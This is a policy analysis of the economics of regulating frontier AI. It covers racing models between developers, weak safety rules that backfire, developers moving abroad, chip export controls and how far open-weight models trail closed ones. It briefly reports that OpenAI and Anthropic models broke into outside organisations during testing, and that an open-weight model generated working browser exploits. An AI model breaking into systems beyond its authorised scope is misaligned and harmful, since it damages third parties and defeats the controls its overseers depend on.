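How a developer divides its safety spending may be more informative about its motives than the total. A developer worried about another export order would invest in checking its users' nationality and in giving officials early access. One worried about liability would buy insurance and keep better records, and one that feared its own models would spend on containment and monitoring. OpenAI's visible spending in the autumn of 2026 was mostly on containment and monitoring. Minutes of the meetings where it decided to pause would be better evidence, but they will probably become public only if someone sues.

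## What economic models predict for competing AI developers

A frontier developer that takes time over safety may lose customers to a rival that does not. The model in the first section had only one firm. With a $10 billion product and a fully credible threat, that firm halved its risk of failing the government's condition three times, at a cost of about $0.35 billion each time. If each halving also delays the release by a month, and each month's delay shifts $0.5 billion of the firm's sales to a rival, the firm stops after two halvings, which leaves a 10% chance of failing instead of 5%. If the rival has to do the same work and is equally late, neither takes sales from the other, and both halve their risk three times.

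The effect of a threat depends on what each developer expects the others to do. Economists and computer scientists published several models of this interaction in 2025 and 2026. None of them includes a ban that firms expect but do not yet face, so the effect of a threat has to be inferred from them.

### A race against a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to make their AI more capable, at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm's AI is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment, with a risk that is either constant or grows with the distance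 above the threshold. The risk depends only on the leader's capability, so the firm behind faces the same risk.

Each firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's improves. If the firms start together at the threshold and race, both firms' profits grow at α − β until a disaster occurs. If they pace, they rise together with the threshold, and their profits grow safely but more slowly, by (1 − *g*)(α − β). A leader that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival keeps advancing.

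Comparing these two costs with the risk of disaster λ gives three outcomes. For a constant risk they are:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can only race. Even a race that will probably end in disaster is worth more to each of them than pacing.
- If λ lies between the two costs, both racing and pacing can last. Each firm would prefer that both paced, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone.
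- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, only pacing lasts, because a leader gains by slowing down whatever its rival does.

The middle outcome exists only because each firm loses when its rival advances. If β were zero, the two costs would be equal and the firms would have no coordination problem. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because the threshold rises faster, so firms that keep to it give up less growth. With α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0 when *g* is 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4 when *g* is 0.8.

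Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If the leader is already far above the threshold, it keeps racing, because waiting for safety research to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while its existing models remained dangerous.

### Adding a threatened ban

Fudenberg and Koh don't model regulation, so the following extends their paper. Suppose both firms believe that whenever the leading model is above the threshold, the government may at any moment permanently ban such models. A ban would end both firms' profits just as a disaster would, so each firm adds the believed rate of a ban to the rate of disaster.

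One of the paper's examples uses α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3. With a constant disaster rate of 0.3 added, the chance of disaster in one unit of the model's time is about 26%. Pacing together is then worth 0.40 times each firm's starting profit, and racing together is worth 1 ÷ (2 + total risk) times that profit.

| Believed rate of a ban | Total risk | Value of racing together | Outcome |
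|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.43 | Only racing |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.42 | Only racing |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.38 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.32 | Only pacing |

The weakest threat makes the firms slightly poorer and changes nothing else. The middle one makes pacing possible but doesn't bring it about, because firms that expect each other to race will keep racing. The government would also have to help them coordinate, for example by announcing a standard that binds both from the same day. A threat is enough by itself only if firms believe the rate is above 0.7. If they think the government is half as likely to act as it claims, they halve the announced rate.

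A temporary ban adds much less risk. If a ban would cost a firm 5% of its remaining value, even a rate of 0.8 adds only 0.04 to the total risk, and the firms still race. Anthropic's 18-day suspension had no visible effect on its value, so the threat of a similar suspension probably belongs near the top of the table.

The table also assumes that the ban hits both firms, as a disaster would. Under a shared penalty, a firm that is level with its rival can't protect itself by slowing down alone, because the rival's model would still trigger the penalty. Fudenberg and Koh rule out racing at high risk because they require a strategy to make sense from every position, including one in which a firm is ahead. But a government can ban one firm's model and leave the other's on sale, and a firm can escape that threat by staying at the threshold, whatever its rival does. With the same numbers, a believed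 rate above 1.0 would make a firm slow down even if it were sure that its rival would race. A lower rate would be enough if the firm expected to win the banned rival's customers. A ban on individual offenders therefore requires less trust between the firms. For the same reason, the carmakers of the 1970s could hold out only while each was confident that the others would fail.

### Models that rivals can't see

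A developer can use a new model in-house long before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. This lets a firm that has agreed to pace race in secret. When the rival finds out, it races too, but it never catches up because both firms are now going at full speed. If discovery takes 0.2 units of time and *g* is one half, the firm that cheated has a lead of 0.1. With β = 1, its profits are about 10% higher than if the two were level, for as long as the race lasts.

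At low risk, pacing is impossible whatever the delay. At intermediate risk, it is possible only if the delay is short enough. With invented numbers, the longest tolerable delay under the paper's formula rises from 0.09 units of time at a total risk of 0.6 to 0.61 at a total risk of 0.9. So a more credible threat of a ban can make up for some secrecy, and more openness can make up for a weaker threat. At high risk, pacing is possible with any delay, but so is racing, at least under the looser test of equilibrium that the paper uses for this case.

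Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies, and name METR, a group that tests frontier models, as an example. The outside auditors that developers are hiring under the White House accord could do this, but the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audit results, and results that go only to a company's own board don't reassure its rivals.

Secrecy matters even more if stopping is permanent. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop development for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If they learn of it only after a delay, both may race until disaster, because a firm that stops first can't count on its rival finding out in time to follow. The result also depends on trust, which is low when each firm thinks the other is likely to be the kind that never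 stops. With low trust the firms always race to disaster, and with intermediate trust they may either stop immediately or never stop.

In this second model, transparency can do harm because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for that confirmation before stopping itself. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can therefore eliminate the outcome in which both firms stop at once, and only much faster detection restores it.

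### How well the two-firm models fit 2026

Several of the assumptions look reasonable. A rival's progress seems to reduce a developer's sales, since competition from OpenAI was one explanation for Anthropic's slower third quarter. Pauses are reversible, as OpenAI showed twice, which favours the newer model over *Racing to Ruin*. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in January that they would prefer to slow down if their rivals did too. Firms in the middle zone should have this preference, though firms that intended to race would have reason to say the same. One developer's trouble can also spread to another, as OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 showed.

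Hidden models can cause harm before their developers deploy them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside organisations during testing. Secret racing therefore exposes rivals to a danger they can't see, and a ban on release alone wouldn't remove it.

The assumption that safety progresses at a fixed speed is also doubtful. Developers do much of the safety research themselves, so a threat that made them spend more on it would push the threshold up faster, which would lower both cutoffs and make pacing easier. Because Fudenberg and Koh leave out safety spending, their model probably understates what a conditional threat could achieve. It also assumes that everyone knows where the threshold is, but no regulator has a way to measure it.

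### How much of the race competition explains

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three laboratories, from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are inputs to the model, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If one rule set every laboratory's research effort to maximise their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and carry a 6% chance of catastrophe.

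In a model with three competing laboratories, each develops AI faster than it would if the three coordinated. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning the market, and each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest.

Gan estimates how much of the 69-point gap in the chance of catastrophe between racing and the common rule is due to the contest for the market. The other force is that each laboratory ignores part of the danger it adds. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75% to 12%, which closes 63 points of the gap, or 91%. If each laboratory first counts all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds three times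 as strongly to any reward for speed.

| Share of the gap that the contest explains | 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed | 25% chance at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Removing it second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

These percentages split the effect of rivalry into two parts and don't measure how much rivalry matters overall. In the broad sense, rivalry explains the whole gap by construction, because a laboratory with no competitors would bear all the danger it creates and have no contest to win.

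The estimates also rest on a guess about how hard laboratories race. Gan set the strength of competition so that laboratories would choose to spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers some support for a research share that high, citing one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Refitting the model to a 75% research share barely changes the top-left figure in the table, which becomes 92%.

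A more serious weakness for studying investment is that the model assumes computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do. Under the common rule, they devote only 0.06% of it to capability research and still reach the end in under six years, because by then they have almost 3,000 times as much. In reality, companies that expected to earn less from new models would probably buy fewer chips. The model therefore can't show whether a rule reduces total spending, only how it shifts effort between uses. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar gap because it assumes that development costs firms nothing.

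Gan's results are discouraging about voluntary restraint. If one laboratory alone cuts its research to the common-rule level, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were also unilateral, since Anthropic did not pause. The White House accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model either, because it leaves each company free to choose its research effort.

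Requiring more safety work helps less when laboratories can respond by doing more capability research. In the model, when a rule raises every laboratory's safety share of computing power from 5% to 25%, they also raise capability research to 75%, the maximum, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. Under a common rule on research, the same safety share would reduce it to about 4%. The model probably exaggerates the offset because laboratories take all the extra computing power from customers, who contribute nothing to their payoff, whereas real developers need those customers' money.

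A threatened ban would give laboratories a reason to slow down, and extending Gan's figures gives a rough estimate of how strong the threat would have to be. For a racing laboratory, arriving a month earlier is worth about 2.75% of its expected payoff. To slow it to the common-rule pace, each month gained would have to raise its own chance of a permanent ban by about 2.7 percentage points, or about 0.5 points in the case with a 25% chance of catastrophe. The ban would have to fall on the laboratory responsible. If it fell on all three, each would again count only a third of the effect of its own speed.

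Approval barriers may also slow a race by reducing the number of competitors, as they did among American drug makers after 1962. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five.

### How a weak safety rule can lower safety

Developers sell their models to companies that adapt them for particular uses, so a law can place a safety duty on either. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one developer and one specialist that adapts its model. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue. The developer first brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist then makes it safer. For both firms, each further improvement in safety costs more than the last.

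In the simplest case, with revenue split evenly, the developer brings safety to 0.25, the specialist adds another 0.25, and each firm earns 0.1875. Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 it already reaches. The developer can then skip safety work entirely, because the specialist must make up the whole 0.4 or give up its revenue. The specialist chooses to make up the 0.4, as it still earns a profit of 0.04. The developer's profit rises to 0.2, and the product is a fifth less safe than without the law.

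Without the law, the specialist would still have added only 0.25, and the developer would have shared in the lost revenue. The law removes this deterrent by guaranteeing that the specialist will make up the shortfall. With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect. In the paper's example, where the firms also bargain over the revenue, a floor of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak floor on the specialist lowers safety however the firms divide the revenue, as long as both get a share.

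A strong rule on both firms has the opposite effect. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Both firms would have liked this deal even without a law, but the specialist would have had no reason to keep its promise once the developer had paid for its part. This may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

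Regulation backfires when it places a weak duty on specialists and none on developers. The American bills that could block models are aimed at frontier developers. In the EU, duties for general-purpose models already apply, while the rules for high-risk systems are still to come. Neither puts the lighter burden on developers, so the result is mainly a reason not to drop the rules for developers while keeping those for specialists.

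### Standards that change nothing and standards that drive firms out

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that a minimum safety standard does not backfire. In its model, several competing companies buy access to one developer's AI. The AI lowers their costs, but its errors cost them money through fines and lost reputation, so they pay for some safety work voluntarily. A standard at or below the level they would choose anyway has no effect.

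As an example with invented numbers, suppose that AI saves a company $40 million, that accidents cost it $100 million divided by its units of safety work, and that each unit costs $1 million. The company chooses 10 units, which leaves a gain of $20 million to share with the developer through fees. A standard requiring 5 units has no effect. A standard of 20 doubles the safety work and cuts the gain to $15 million. Above about 37 units, the company loses money on the AI and stops using it. The developer's fees come out of the same gain, so too strict a standard can also drive the developer out of the market.

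The two models reach different results because they make different assumptions about how the downstream company responds when the developer cuts corners. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the company adds the same amount of safety regardless, so it fills the gap only if a legal floor forces it to. In Tsoy's, the company fills the gap by itself up to the level it wants, so a weak floor gives the developer no new opportunity to cut corners. Neither paper tests which assumption is more realistic. A hospital with expert staff may well notice a less safe model and do more testing, while a small business probably has no way of telling.

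Tsoy considers ordinary errors, such as bad advice or offensive output, but not catastrophic risks. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought the product, so companies would do less on their own to prevent it, and even a modest standard would probably require them to do more. The White House accord's minimum standards may be an early test of this, since they would change nothing if they only described what the six companies already do.

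Both models assume that firms know the rule before they invest and that the government always enforces it (*c* = 1 in the first section's terms). Developers in 2026 can't count on clear rules or certain enforcement, so a standard that would bind in these models may not bind in practice. This uncertainty also makes exit less likely, because a firm that expects the government to relax a strict standard can stay in the market and wait.

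## Whether frontier AI development would move abroad

An American developer that faced a ban could move its headquarters, model training or staff abroad, or serve customers in other countries instead. The benefit of moving depends on what the law forbids. A ban on release covers customers in the country that imposes it, no matter where the model was trained, so a model trained in Toronto would be as illegal to sell in Texas as one trained in California. A developer can escape a ban on development by doing the work in another country, because that ban applies only where people do the work.

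### Which laws give a developer a reason to leave

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would earn $35 billion from American customers and $25 billion from customers elsewhere, and that moving its development abroad would cost $15 billion in new sites and lost time.

| American law | Earnings if the developer stays ($bn) | Earnings if it moves ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Bans sales to Americans | 25 | 10 |
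| Bans sales to anyone, including exports | 0 | 10 |
| Bans development but lets Americans buy foreign models | 0 | 45 |
| Bans development and sales to Americans | 0 | 10 |

This developer would stay in the United States only under a ban limited to American sales. If moving cost $30 billion, it would leave only if Americans could still buy its model from abroad. A large American market therefore discourages developers from moving abroad to escape a development ban only if the law also bars American sales of models trained elsewhere.

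Two of the proposals now before Congress, the SAFE AI Act draft and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would restrict development as well as release. Such rules give developers the strongest reason to train abroad. They also come closest to addressing the danger that models pose inside a company, where the 2026 break-ins began. If Congress dropped them for fear that developers would move abroad, it would leave that danger unaddressed.

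### What a new site would need

Many people expect developers to stay because the United States has most of the computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) catalogued 500 AI computing clusters and found that the United States had about 75% of their combined performance in March 2025, against 15% for China. The catalogue covered only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power, and the figures are well over a year old. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which runs export controls, still calls the country "the global leader in advanced computing" but does not give its share of computing power.

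Moving development abroad would take a great deal of money and electricity. The largest cluster in the catalogue drew about 300 megawatts. If the trend since 2019 continued, the largest in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and $200 billion of hardware. In 2025, OpenAI and its partners in the Stargate project put the price of 10 gigawatts of American data centres at $500 billion, or about $50 billion a gigawatt. At that price, reproducing OpenAI's 2025 capacity of 1.9 gigawatts abroad would cost roughly $95 billion. Anthropic raised more than that in its share sale, so a leading developer could probably find the money. A developer that moved would also have to keep paying for the capacity it left behind, and Anthropic's computing contracts come to roughly $800 billion.

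The Gulf is the most obvious place for frontier developers to move. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster. The American and Emirati governments agreed on it in May 2025, and OpenAI and Oracle signed up to operate it. The first gigawatt is about half the capacity OpenAI had that year. The full cluster would be big enough for a frontier developer to train models there.

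Data centre projects abroad are slow. Fourteen months after the Abu Dhabi agreement, the US government was still settling who could receive chips there. A developer that expected a development ban in 2028 would have to commit to foreign sites now, so the threat of a ban could shift investment abroad before any law passed. This effect would be hard to detect, because cheap energy and government money also attract data centres to the Gulf.

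### Who may receive American chips

The United States can also use its control of chip exports to make it difficult for AI developers to move abroad. Under a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, advanced chips can go to the United Arab Emirates without a licence only if the Commerce Department has approved every recipient. The approved list includes Emirati government agencies and local subsidiaries of some large American cloud companies. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* names G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and its subsidiary Core42 as the only two commercial Emirati firms on the list. Their approval lapses in April 2027 unless they "become US companies", a phrase the rule doesn't define.

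According to Conventus Law, American AI companies also need the Commerce Department's approval to get these chips. A developer that moved to Abu Dhabi to escape an American ban would therefore need permission from the department that three of the bills would put in charge of enforcing the ban.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for a company headquartered in the United States. The exemption requires monthly reports, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). An American developer can therefore build in Malaysia fairly easily, but would lose the exemption if it moved its headquarters to Singapore. The rule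 was aimed at smuggling to China, but it would also penalise the kind of move that a ban might provoke.

These rules change often, which adds to the risk of building abroad. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have limited chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration never enforced it, said in May 2025 that it would rescind it, and formally did so only with the November rule. By then it had given up on a replacement. A company that planned a site in Malaysia during those eighteen months could not have known which rules would apply when the site opened.

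Chinese companies have already shown that training can move abroad while the company and its staff stay where they are. Some rent the best American chips in Southeast Asia because they can't buy them. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has served Chinese customers from data centres in the region, including in Malaysia. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China.

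The November rule is meant to close this route. A supplier now needs a licence for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of a standard measure of chip performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips. Existing sites have 90 days to comply. A similar rule could apply to an American developer that moved abroad, but the US government would first have to treat one of its own companies as it treats Chinese ones.

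American control over chips has two weaknesses. The government is often late to catch people who break the rules, and the control works only if the government wants to use it. In January the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on selling the H200 to China, according to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. It went from presuming that it would refuse a licence to judging each application on its merits.

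### Headquarters and staff

A company gains little by moving only its headquarters, since a development ban would still cover its American laboratories and a release ban would still cover its American sales. Staff can move more easily. A few hundred researchers can be working in London or Zurich within months, and it would be hard to stop them by American law.

The June order against Anthropic also covered the company's foreign employees. This gave them a reason to join a foreign developer, because the order did not cover that developer's models. Leaving the country without changing employers would not have helped them, since the order applied to foreigners everywhere. A longer order of the same kind could drive away foreign researchers even if the company never moved.

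Researchers who leave need computing power to do frontier work, so they would probably be most useful to a developer that already had it. When the European market closed to genetically modified crops, product development moved elsewhere but laboratories stayed, as BASF's partial move showed. A ban on developing AI could have the reverse effect, driving out research while sales staff stayed with their customers.

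### How far behind open-weight models are

Opponents of a ban usually point to rivals that American law can't reach, especially Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. Estimates of how far these companies trail American developers vary by a factor of about three.

| Measure | How far the best open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
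| Artificial Analysis index, mid-2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The Epoch figures come from *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The average gap of eight points on Epoch's general index, which combines many tests, is about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives the Artificial Analysis figure for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The benchmark comparison comes from *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

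The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to capability. A developer can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes its model look more capable than it is. Open-weight models do much better on public tests than on private ones, as one would expect if some of their apparent progress came from such training.

The trend is also uncertain. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap shrank from almost ten months around the end of 2024 to between two and three and a half months. In the LessWrong comparison, it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. All these figures compare released models. American developers have had more capable unreleased models, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, so their real lead is longer.

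### China's controls on its own models

Chinese developers also need approval to release generative AI to the public at home. Since 2023, they have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms first. The Chinese government is now adding controls on what goes abroad.

On 16 October China published a draft list of 40 technologies to add to its export controls, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The bans would cover core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) reports that the restrictions could apply to models with at least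 two trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size.

The draft has large exceptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Open-source releases and Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas would get simplified licences. Anything already public would be exempt. China would control the transfer of a model but not access to it, whereas the American order in June restricted access.

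By 22 October, six days after the draft rules came out and before they were final, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Its source was an account linked to state television, which had reason to make the process look easy. In July, officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, so the industry had some warning. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. A rule that allows open releases today could block them later with little change to its text.

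Moonshot provides the clearest case of safety work by a developer outside American law. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That is still far above the previous model's 33%. But Moonshot gave up some of the capability that helps sell the model, which no American regulator could have required it to do.

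Its motives are unclear. A developer has to filter training data before it trains on them, so the October draft came too late to be the cause. Beijing's worries about hacking were already public, and Moonshot may have expected rules. It may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers, or simply thought that publishing a top-class hacking tool was a bad idea. The company published the weights on 4 November, and by early December K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's newer Progress Index, according to Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

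### Research at Chinese firms under American sanctions

If the United States banned some AI development at home, it would probably rely on chip controls to stop China from overtaking it. Studies of earlier sanctions give some idea of whether cutting off a firm's access to technology slows its research. The Entity List names organisations that can receive American technology only under licence, and the United States added 411 Chinese organisations to it between 2018 and 2022.

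Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, studied manufacturing and IT firms on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022. The firms the US government sanctions tend to be more productive and to receive more subsidies than others. Hayakawa and Yang therefore matched each sanctioned firm with an unsanctioned one similar in productivity, capital per worker, state ownership and subsidies, and compared how the two changed.

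The sanctioned firms' R&D spending did not change by a statistically significant amount. Their total assets fell by about 6% and their government subsidies rose by about 23%. The fall in assets was not statistically significant under a second method that allowed for firms joining the list at different times.

Three 2024 studies (Anwar et al., Shen et al. and Hu et al.) found the opposite, that sanctioned firms innovated more. They measured innovation by patents or by R&D as a share of assets. Hayakawa and Yang think the share is misleading because it can rise when a firm's assets fall. If a firm keeps spending 6 on research while its assets fall from 100 to 94, the share rises from 6% to almost 6.4%. This explains only part of the disagreement, since Hu et al. also found a rise in R&D spending itself in one estimate, though that estimate did not match sanctioned firms with similar unsanctioned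 ones. A fourth study, by Cao et al., found that sanctioned firms filed fewer patents.

The comparison could also miss an effect that sanctioned and unsanctioned firms share. A chip designer that saw a competitor go onto the list might well have started developing its own alternatives in case it was next. If both firms increased their research equally, the study would find no difference. There is some evidence that firms acted on their expectations. Those whose licence applications the government would judge case by case built up inventories, probably to prepare for a stricter rule, while those that could expect a refusal got more subsidies.

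The sample leaves out some of the firms that matter most for AI. Huawei, which has no shares on either exchange, went onto the list in 2019, and its R&D spending rose from 131.6 billion yuan that year to 161.5 billion in 2022. DeepSeek was not publicly traded either. Overall, the research gives little reason to expect sanctions to cut Chinese firms' R&D spending, at least while the state helps to pay for it. Sanctions could still reduce what that money buys, and for AI they probably do, because training needs chips as well as researchers.

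### Whether a ban would hand the lead to China

Opponents of strict American rules often argue that China would take over frontier AI development. How likely this is depends mainly on how long a ban lasts and whether it covers development as well as deployment.

Suppose the United States stopped developers from building more capable models for a year while Chinese companies kept up their pace. If the Chinese companies started four months behind, they would finish the year eight months ahead. If they started nine months behind, they would finish three months ahead. The United States would lose the lead in both cases, which is a serious argument against a long development ban that other countries don't join.

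The calculation probably exaggerates how fast Chinese developers would catch up. They learn partly from American models, for example by training on their outputs, and would have less to learn if those models stopped improving. They would also have to develop new methods themselves, with fewer of the best chips. But they might attract researchers and investors who left the United States because of the ban, and nobody has estimated the size of either effect.

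A ban that covers only release is much less dangerous to the American lead. Developers could keep training their models and using them in-house, so the gap between Chinese models and the best American ones would stay about the same. Developers would lose revenue, though, and a long ban would eventually leave them with less to spend on the next model. The 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models was about a seventh as long as the four-month gap on Epoch AI's general index.

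China could also slow its own development. It already controls AI releases at home, and in September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They are still far from agreeing to limit development, but such an agreement would make the argument about handing China the lead largely irrelevant.

### Customers who leave without any laboratory moving

A ban could cause the United States to lose its influence over AI even if no laboratory moved abroad, because customers could switch to foreign open-weight models. Most would have little reason to switch at first. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, for example, customers could still use Anthropic's older models and its American competitors' models.

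According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, many buyers pay for the most capable closed model, then switch to a much cheaper open one once it can do the task. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain share in repetitive automation. These are one writer's judgements, but they fit the size of the capability gap. A ban on the newest American models would leave customers choosing between American models from a few months earlier and open-weight models of similar ability at a lower price. The ban would not affect a company that uses models to sort invoices. A software company that needs the best model would probably wait out a short ban, but start testing foreign alternatives if the ban lasted longer than the gap.

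A release ban that covered exports would also push European companies toward foreign models. They could switch as easily as American companies, and they have some practice doing without the newest products because developers have delayed several European launches.

In principle, a release ban also binds foreign developers who sell to Americans. Congress could bar American cloud companies from hosting models that had not passed a review. Enforcing the ban against people who download the weights and run them on their own machines would be much harder, and the government's current testing scheme does not cover open-weight models.

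This limits how long a ban can keep a dangerous ability out of circulation. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. On Epoch's measure of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. If the gap stays the same, keeping an American model with new hacking abilities off the market would give defenders about half a year to fix their software before anyone could download an equivalent.
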